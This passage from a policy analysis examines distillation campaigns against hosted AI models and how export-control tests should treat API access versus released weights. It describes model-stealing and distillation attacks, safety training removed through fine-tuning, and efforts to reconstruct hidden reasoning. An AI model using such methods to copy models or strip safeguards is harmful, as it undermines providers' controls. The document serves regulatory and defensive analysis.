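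Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing the earlier ones. The total is small if the student would probably have written the same answer. The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula, and the student can have a different size and design. Training produces new weights that behave like the teacher on prompts similar to the training prompts, but may behave quite differently on others.

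"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 technique in which a student model learns to match all the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible outputs. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90 per cent and "Sydney" 8 per cent as the next word after "The capital of Australia is", the student learns both numbers, whereas a saved answer contains only the word "Canberra". According to Interconnects, API customers can't use this technique because providers don't reveal the information it needs.

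AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. This training somewhat changed the values of Qwen's existing 72 billion weights, but none of the weights came from o1.

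*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through an API, for less than $20 in queries. This is a small part of each model, and the attack did not recover the other layers, which do most of the computation. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make such attacks harder.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

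Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek asked Claude in some requests to grade answers against a list of criteria, and in others to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

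Anthropic's later figures were much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives these figures, which come from a September report and cover different periods for different companies.

| Company | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none given | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
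| MiniMax | over 13 million | none given |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none given | over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none given | over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

OpenAI made similar accusations but gave no comparable numbers. In a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee on 12 February, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Google cited a case of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

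In April, a US House committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of such campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent government departments a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, which MeriTalk lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

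ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and that four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions. AsiaOne reports that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Distillation is standard. Anthropic says that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and its complaint is about false accounts and broken terms. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, adds that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. In that case, though, the Chinese developers had offered the weights to everyone.

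The counts come from the company whose model the others allegedly harvested, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American technology-policy group SCSP, labels them as allegations. Even if the counts are all correct, they measure how much the companies collected rather than how much their models learned.

### How much ability carries over

Early research found that imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. The models copied ChatGPT's confident style, and paid raters judged about 70 per cent of their answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models gained little of its knowledge, and they hardly improved on tests of particular skills, except on tasks well covered by their training data.

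Those students were weak models learning from short answers. DeepSeek got a very different result in January 2025, when the teacher was its reasoning model R1, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On a difficult mathematics competition, the student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems and R1 solved 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model without a teacher, through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever worked. That version solved 47.0 per cent.

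A good teacher model can pass on most of a narrow skill to a student model capable enough to learn it. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning, whereas providers of hosted models now tend to hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from the outside, presumably because it is so useful for training.

Interconnects tried to estimate how much the February campaigns could have helped the companies train their models. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. By comparison, the developers of Olmo 3, an American open model, used 20 billion tokens for one stage of training on example answers. Moonshot and MiniMax therefore had enough to improve a model noticeably, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter.

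If the September figures are right, that judgement about DeepSeek is out of date, because they give it 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks. At the same assumed length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. This is only a rough guide to the change in scale, because nobody outside the company knows how long the exchanges were or how many it used.

Interconnects gives two other reasons for doubt that don't depend on volume. Answers from a strong teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, so choosing and mixing the data is a research problem. The best models also now need a great deal of reinforcement learning. A teacher can write the tasks and perhaps mark the attempts, but the student has to make the attempts itself. Producing them takes up most of the computing, so a company without many chips can't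 make up for the shortage by buying API credits.

People disagree about how much Chinese models owe to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial. SCSP says you can't use benchmark scores to separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation, which seems right. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train the same model with and without the American models' answers.

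A model can come close to another overall and still lack particular abilities. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but Kimi K3 did much worse than the best US models in the British and American government hacking tests in July. In a memo quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios also concedes that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

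A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from, however. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling, but Interconnects had already given a counterexample. A version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, probably in large part because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

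### Availability after a delay

Plover's developer could put its argument like this:

1. Wide access to Heron lets other companies collect enough answers to train a comparable model.
2. Some of those companies publish their weights.
3. So weights as good as Heron's will soon be public.
4. So a licence requirement for Plover's weights, which are no better than Heron's, achieves almost nothing.

Cost is not much of an obstacle to the first step for a large company. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, so 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $7.5 million to $20 million, or less if many were input tokens, which cost a fifth as much. But the company also needs a good model to start from, researchers who know how to use the data, and chips for the rest of the training. The gang that wants to attack waterworks has none of these and would have to wait for a company to do the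 work and publish the result.

Detection is a more serious obstacle, though providers were slow to make it effective. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but by then MiniMax had already switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. SCSP dates those exchanges to between 22 April and 5 June. If the later total of 151 million exchanges for May to July is comparable, at least 122 million more followed in the eight weeks after 5 June, so finding the campaign had evidently not stopped it.

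By October, Anthropic was reporting more success. According to EconoTimes, early results showed that new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data and 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of the model's reasoning. Even a 90 per cent cut would leave a campaign of Alibaba's size with about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as all three companies in the February account, while a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million. Whether the first step of the argument holds for Heron therefore depends on what the provider does, and may change from month to month.

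The second step holds for some companies. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all published strong models. But Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of running by far the largest campaign, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. If Alibaba had distilled Heron into a model like that, the public would have a second hosted service but no weights to download.

The third step has a gap because customers can collect only the answers the service gives them. If Heron's filters block most questions about attacking waterworks, the saved answers will contain few good attacks. When Fable 5's filters flag a request as distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it, so a student trained on those answers learns from Opus. Even with filters, a student that becomes a better programmer from harmless examples may also become a better hacker, and Anthropic warns that it probably won't inherit the teacher's safeguards.

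Suppose the best downloadable model can break into 35 of the 100 test systems. A company then distils Heron, which can break into 60, and publishes a model that can break into 40. Plover can also break into 60, so releasing its weights would now add 20 systems to what the gang could do with a download, instead of 25. Distillation would have weakened the case for controlling Plover only a little, because the published model would still fall 20 systems short of Heron.

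Even where all three steps hold, the lag of open-weight models, which is closer to half a year in hacking, gives defenders time to fix flaws. A control that lasts half a year is therefore still useful, though less so than a permanent one. Distillation can explain only part of how quickly open-weight models catch up, but a regulator deciding about Plover doesn't need to know how much.

The regulator also doesn't need to predict whether someone will publish a model as good as Plover. If someone does, Plover's developer can cite that model instead of Heron. If no one does, a prediction that they would was wrong. If the developer released Plover's weights early on the ground that a similar model was coming, it would make that prediction true itself.

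For the same reason, the argument is risky for Teal's developer. If wide access to hosted models leads others to publish copies of their abilities, a government may conclude that it should restrict that access.

### Recovering source code from object code

The Commerce Department could argue that giving a foreigner access to a model may amount to releasing it, if enough use lets them build its equal through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5 replies that sharing object code isn't a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes recover source code from it. Recovery is slow, and the result is usually messy, without the original comments or the names of variables and functions.

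In two respects, Anthropic's position is better than the analogy with reverse engineering suggests. Reverse-engineering a program reveals how that program works, whereas distilling a model produces a different model and doesn't reveal the original model's weights. A reverse engineer also has all the object code and can study it for as long as necessary, while a distiller has to keep querying the model, and the provider can refuse those queries.

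Commerce could reasonably reply that the essay refers to a "bare possibility", while by September 2026 three government agencies were describing distillation as an industry. A regulator who worries about what a model can do may also care more about a working imitation than a perfect copy. The government accepted the risk of reverse engineering when it wrote the exclusion for object code into the regulations, but that doesn't oblige it to accept a similar risk for another kind of item.

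But this reply supports a rule against distilling much better than it supports the June order. The order applied to every foreigner from the first question, including a customer in Lagos who asks Fable to correct 50 letters and collects nothing that could train a rival model. If access became a release only because of distillation, it would do so only after some number of answers, perhaps a hundred thousand or ten million, and the EAR provide no way to choose that number.

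Congress and the White House have mostly treated distillation as misconduct by particular companies, to be investigated and sanctioned. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that current export controls don't cover it. The January 2025 rule on weights came closest to covering it, by counting a hosted teacher model's training towards that of a student model that had learned heavily from the teacher's unpublished answers. Even that rule treated the student as a separate item with its own licence requirement. If a Chinese company distilled Heron and posted the student's weights online, those weights would count as published under the EAR, but Heron's own weights would still be secret.

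## Testing the capability or the item: the arguments and the hard cases

Most arguments for freeing Plover's weights rely on the capability test, because their premise is that the public already has what people can do with Heron. Most arguments for keeping the licence requirement rely on the item test, under which only a copy of the weights counts. Each test works poorly in some cases that the other handles well.

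### The argument for the capability test

In full, the argument is:

1. Controls on AI models exist to prevent harmful use.
2. The harm depends on what users can do with a model, whoever holds the weights.
3. Users can already do it through an API.
4. So controlling the weights adds nothing.

Hugging Face (2024), which runs a popular site for sharing models, came close to this position. It told NTIA that an API with plenty of computing power makes a model much more widely available, whether or not anyone can get the weights. According to NTIA, Meta also wanted officials to compare the risks of open models with those of closed ones. The full argument is a reconstruction that goes further than either company's statement.

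The premise that controls exist to prevent harmful use is true of the waterworks rule but not of every export control. A government may also want to stay ahead of its rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe US policy as partly an attempt to reserve the best models for the United States. Someone with the weights can study them to build a competing system, as Just Security points out, so a control with that aim would still have a purpose even if every foreigner had a Heron account. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying rivals access doesn't work, since Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of restrictions on chips. If they are right, the government should drop the aim whether or not Heron has an API.

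Reddie supports the premise about what users can do, arguing that the most strategically important risks of advanced AI come from use, not possession. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives an example from late 2025. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and some software of its own to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

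The best objection is that harm also depends on how long users can carry on. Suppose each attack through Heron has a one in four chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The average number of attacks per account is then:

1 ÷ 0.25 = 4

A gang with Plover's weights has no such limit. Someone defending the capability test could reply that providers miss most misuse and that banned users come back. If each attack has a one in a hundred chance of getting the account closed, a gang using the API averages 100 attacks per account. Ten accounts would give it about 1,000, which for most gangs is as good as having no limit.

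The objection is therefore only as good as the provider's ability to detect misuse. Hugging Face made a similar point by listing conditions under which open weights can be riskier than an API:

- attackers need a kind of fine-tuning that the API doesn't offer;
- software can easily recognise malicious content;
- the safeguards withstand basic attempts to evade them.

Recognising malicious content is hard in hacking, but providers have become better at it since 2024, which strengthens the case for treating weights differently.

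Whether users "can already do it through an API" depends on the service and on how the assessor measures it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, proposes judging a hosted model as it actually runs, with its safeguards on, and open weights by the most that a well-resourced team could get out of them by fine-tuning. By that method, Heron breaks into 15 of the 100 test systems and Plover into at least 60.

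But customers can sometimes remove a hosted model's safeguards too. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning API. Another team undid the safety training of the open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Toh and Jain think the important difference is that a provider can detect an attack through its API and revoke the attacker's access. A provider can do this if it checks what its customers are training the model to do.

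Even if all three premises were true, the "adds nothing" conclusion would hold only while Heron's API stayed available. As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Plover's developer could fairly object that a regulator might use this reasoning to put off every release forever, so the regulator has to estimate how much waiting is worth.

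### The argument for the item test

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. Nobody can recall a copy.
2. Officials can apply a rule only if they can check the facts it depends on.
3. Only publication of the item is both final and visible.
4. So only publication should make something "available".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses a version of this test in its definition of "published", though it has not defended the test in these terms.

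The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes releases of weights as irreversible, which supports the premise about recall. Very large models are a partial exception. NTIA noted that they are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. A government could press the few companies with enough chips to stop running a model. But takedowns would mostly affect people who were not very determined. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central site for a government to shut down, and a foreign army with its own data centre would ignore a takedown request.

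One objection to the premise about checkable facts is that a fact can be easy to check but of little use to officials. They can find out in a minute that nobody can download Plover, but they still will not know whether a licence requirement would protect any waterworks. Officials can also measure capabilities, and in 2024 NTIA recommended that the government track the capability gap between open and proprietary models and compare it with set thresholds.

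However, outsiders cannot check such measurements as easily as they can check whether a file is on a public website. The results depend on the choice of tests, and a provider can change its filters the day after a test. Governments may also keep their criteria secret, in which case a company cannot work out where it stands. The June 2026 executive order provides for a classified threshold to decide which models the government previews, and RUSI complains that outsiders cannot see the criteria.

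But publication is not always visible. GitHub told NTIA that most things people post online remain obscure, and a leaked file might sit on a small forum for weeks before officials notice it. A large public API is much easier to see, but its provider can close it. The premise still holds for a file released for download on a well-known site, because that release is visible and practically impossible to undo.

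The strict item test has a more serious problem with question B, because it considers only the model itself. If anyone could download a better model than Plover, Plover's weights would still count as unavailable, and its developer would need a licence that protected nothing. BIS avoided this in its 2025 rule by also exempting closed weights that were less powerful than the best open ones.

Some critics think the test exempts too much. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the exemption for published weights made the 2025 rule "largely symbolic", because models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen qualified automatically. The exemption makes sense for weights that are already widely available, but it gives the government no say in whether a developer should publish the next model's weights. To have a say, the government would have to review the model before release.

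In August 2026, by contrast, the White House left open models out of its voluntary review of advanced models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials wanted to encourage American open models, and that reviewing safeguards is fairly pointless if anyone can remove them. But the review is supposed to examine hacking capabilities, which remain after the safeguards are removed. If copies of released weights are permanent, a review before release is more useful for open models than for hosted ones.

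The most common-sense objection to the item test is that a capability counts as unavailable even if hundreds of millions of people use it, as they do with the most popular hosted models. Defenders can answer that only the weights are unavailable, which is true and settles question A but doesn't help with question C. If a regulator decided whether Teal's API needed a licence by asking whether anyone could download Heron, it would treat a service with 100,000 customers as unavailable to the public.

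### Two tests in between

Two other tests are meant to keep what is right in each argument. Both were devised for analysis and do not come from a statute or a published proposal.

Under the *equal-terms test*, a capability counts as available only if the public can use it without a provider watching, change it as they like, and keep it whatever the provider decides. Another developer's weights can satisfy this test, so it avoids a pointless licence for Plover when a better model is free to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists similar properties of open weights, including that the developer cannot withdraw access or monitor use.

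Under the *split test*, hosted availability counts when a regulator is deciding about access to another hosted model (question C). When the regulator is deciding about weights (question B), only comparable weights that the public can download count. Teal's developer could therefore rely on Heron, but Plover's could not.

Several proposals separate the two decisions in this way. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22, would give BIS power over remote access as a category separate from exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Toh and Jain want regulators to sort models into three tiers, mainly by capability and risk. Vetted organisations could use top-tier models through a hosted service, but the public could not download them. Regulators can therefore judge models by what they can do without adopting the capability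 test of availability.

Tse and colleagues also treat the decisions separately, though they include proprietary models when they estimate what an open release would add. They would set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a hosted model. Suppose a regulator followed them and allowed hosted models that can break into up to 70 of the 100 test systems, but allowed the export of weights only for models that can break into up to 50. The regulator could let Teal's developer serve a model that scores 60 and still refuse to let Plover's developer export the weights of a model with the same score.

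Tse and colleagues would let developers offer models in the middle of their risk scale through an API while evaluating whether to release the weights. They say Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model, then customers got access through an API, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. If an API made the capability available for every purpose, those last evaluations would have been unnecessary.

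### Six cases

The table applies the four tests to six cases. It assumes that the model can break into waterworks as well as Plover can, that any filters fail to stop this, and that nobody else offers a comparable model. In the case of the leaked weights, anyone can download them from a site. In the last case, the developer sells sealed servers to any buyer. A server answers its owner's requests without contacting the developer, but the owner cannot read, copy or change the weights inside.

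| Case | Item test | Capability test | Equal-terms test | Split test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free worldwide API | No | Yes | No | Access: yes. Weights: no |
| API closed to some countries | No | Yes where it is open, doubtful elsewhere | No | Access: yes where it is open. Weights: no |
| API with fine-tuning | No | Yes, including what customers can add by fine-tuning | No, because the provider can watch and withdraw it | Access: yes. Weights: no |
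| Leaked weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Access: yes. Weights: yes |
| Open weights too large for most users to run | Yes | Yes for anyone who can rent computers or find a host | Yes for those who can run them privately | Access: yes, if someone hosts them. Weights: yes |
| Weights locked inside hardware at a customer's site | No | Yes | No, because the owner cannot change them | Access: yes. Weights: no |

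Heron's free worldwide API shows a weakness in the equal-terms test. Heron fails the test because its provider monitors customers and can cut them off. A regulator applying the test to Teal would therefore ignore Heron, even though Teal's developer would also monitor its customers and could cut them off. The regulator could instead require terms equal to those of whatever it is deciding about. Heron would then count for Teal but not for Plover, which is the same result as under the split test.

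When an API is closed to some countries, its availability to the public has to be judged by location. If Heron's developer refuses customers in Brazil, the service does little to support a plan to sell Plover there, even under the capability test. But the official list of countries is only a starting point because, as Just Security notes, users can give a false location. A regulator should look at what people in Brazil can actually get, and how reliably.

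A fine-tuning API is the kind of service that comes closest to providing a copy of the model. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override a hosted model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm. An assessor should therefore test both Heron as supplied and the versions customers can make by fine-tuning it. If the provider never checks customers' training data, their fine-tuning is unobserved in practice. But the provider could start checking at any time, which Plover's developer could not do after releasing the weights.

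For leaked weights, all four tests give the same result once anyone can download the file. They are harder to apply when only some people have it. In its 2024 consultation, NTIA asked whether weights should count as widely available once they reach a certain number of entities, such as 10,000 or a million. Hugging Face gave no number in its answer, and a number alone would be a poor measure of danger. Ten copies held by criminal gangs might threaten waterworks more than 10,000 held by universities, though a licence requirement would be more obviously futile with 10,000 copies than with ten.

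When open weights are too large for most people to run, whether they count as publicly available depends on whom the control is meant to stop. Tse and colleagues divide possible attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's. They expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, one of those groups could remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for others to use. People without enough chips would still need a host, which can close their accounts, so the weights might be fully available only to groups that can run them, such as an army.

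The sealed server resembles a retail encryption program of 2000. Its owner has a working product that the maker cannot monitor or take back, but the owner cannot change how it works. The server therefore meets two of the three conditions of the equal-terms test, unless it regularly needs a new code from the developer to keep running. The answer under the item test depends on how secure the lock is, because a buyer who broke it would have a copy of the weights.

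BIS's 2025 rule, now repealed, offers a way to handle a sealed server shipped abroad. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes licence exceptions that depended on security measures, and security conditions for storing certain advanced models in risky locations. Under that approach, shipping the server would probably still export the weights inside it. Strong security would be a reason to allow the export, but it would not justify treating the weights as public.

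### What mistakes cost

A regulator that wrongly treats a capability as available may lift controls on a dangerous model. Wrongly treating a capability as unavailable blocks useful work and trade without preventing much harm. How bad each mistake is depends on whether the decision concerns weights or access.

Suppose the regulator can hold Plover's weights back for a year while it learns more. Let p be the chance that releasing them would cause serious harm beyond what people could do with Heron, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if:

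p × H > C

If p is 5 per cent, H is $2 billion and C is $50 million, the expected harm is $100 million and the regulator should wait. Now suppose Teal's API carries the same chance of the same harm, but the regulator could shut it after the first attacks, when only a twentieth of the harm had happened. The expected harm is then:

0.05 × $100 million = $5 million

Delaying Teal would also cost $50 million, so the regulator should let its developer open the API. The figures are invented, but they show how a regulator can reasonably treat two equally capable models differently. An API has less of an advantage over released weights if attackers could do all the damage in a day, before anyone shut it down. The case for holding Plover back also weakens if another company is about to publish equally good weights.

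Nobody knows p with much confidence. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to the added harm from gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

Wrongly restricting access can also do lasting harm. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June order damaged foreign users' trust in American AI even though Commerce reversed it within weeks. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards using open-weight models and building their own, though it doubts this will make them truly independent. A foreign business that has rebuilt its products around a Chinese model may not switch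 back when the American one becomes available again.

Those losses came from cutting off a service that people already used. Refusing to license Plover's weights would be less disruptive, since no outsider depends on them yet, but it could still do harm. The overseas buyer might be a water company that wants to search its own control systems for flaws without showing them to an American provider. Tse and colleagues count such private defensive work among the benefits of open weights. Databricks, a data and AI company, told NTIA that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh their added risks, even for frontier models. If Databricks is right, waiting costs more than $50 million in cases like Plover's, and a regulator should wait less often.

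The split test fits these consequences better than the other three tests. A regulator using it would demand stronger evidence before weights are released, because a mistaken release can't be undone, and would be slower to restrict a service when customers can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

It could still be too lenient about access. Hugging Face pointed out that a controlled service can do more total harm than open weights because many more people use it. If one in a thousand of Heron's 100,000 customers attacked a waterworks, there would be 100 attackers, perhaps far more than the number of people who would ever get hold of Plover. Heron's popularity would then be a good reason not to single out Teal, and also a reason to reexamine Heron.
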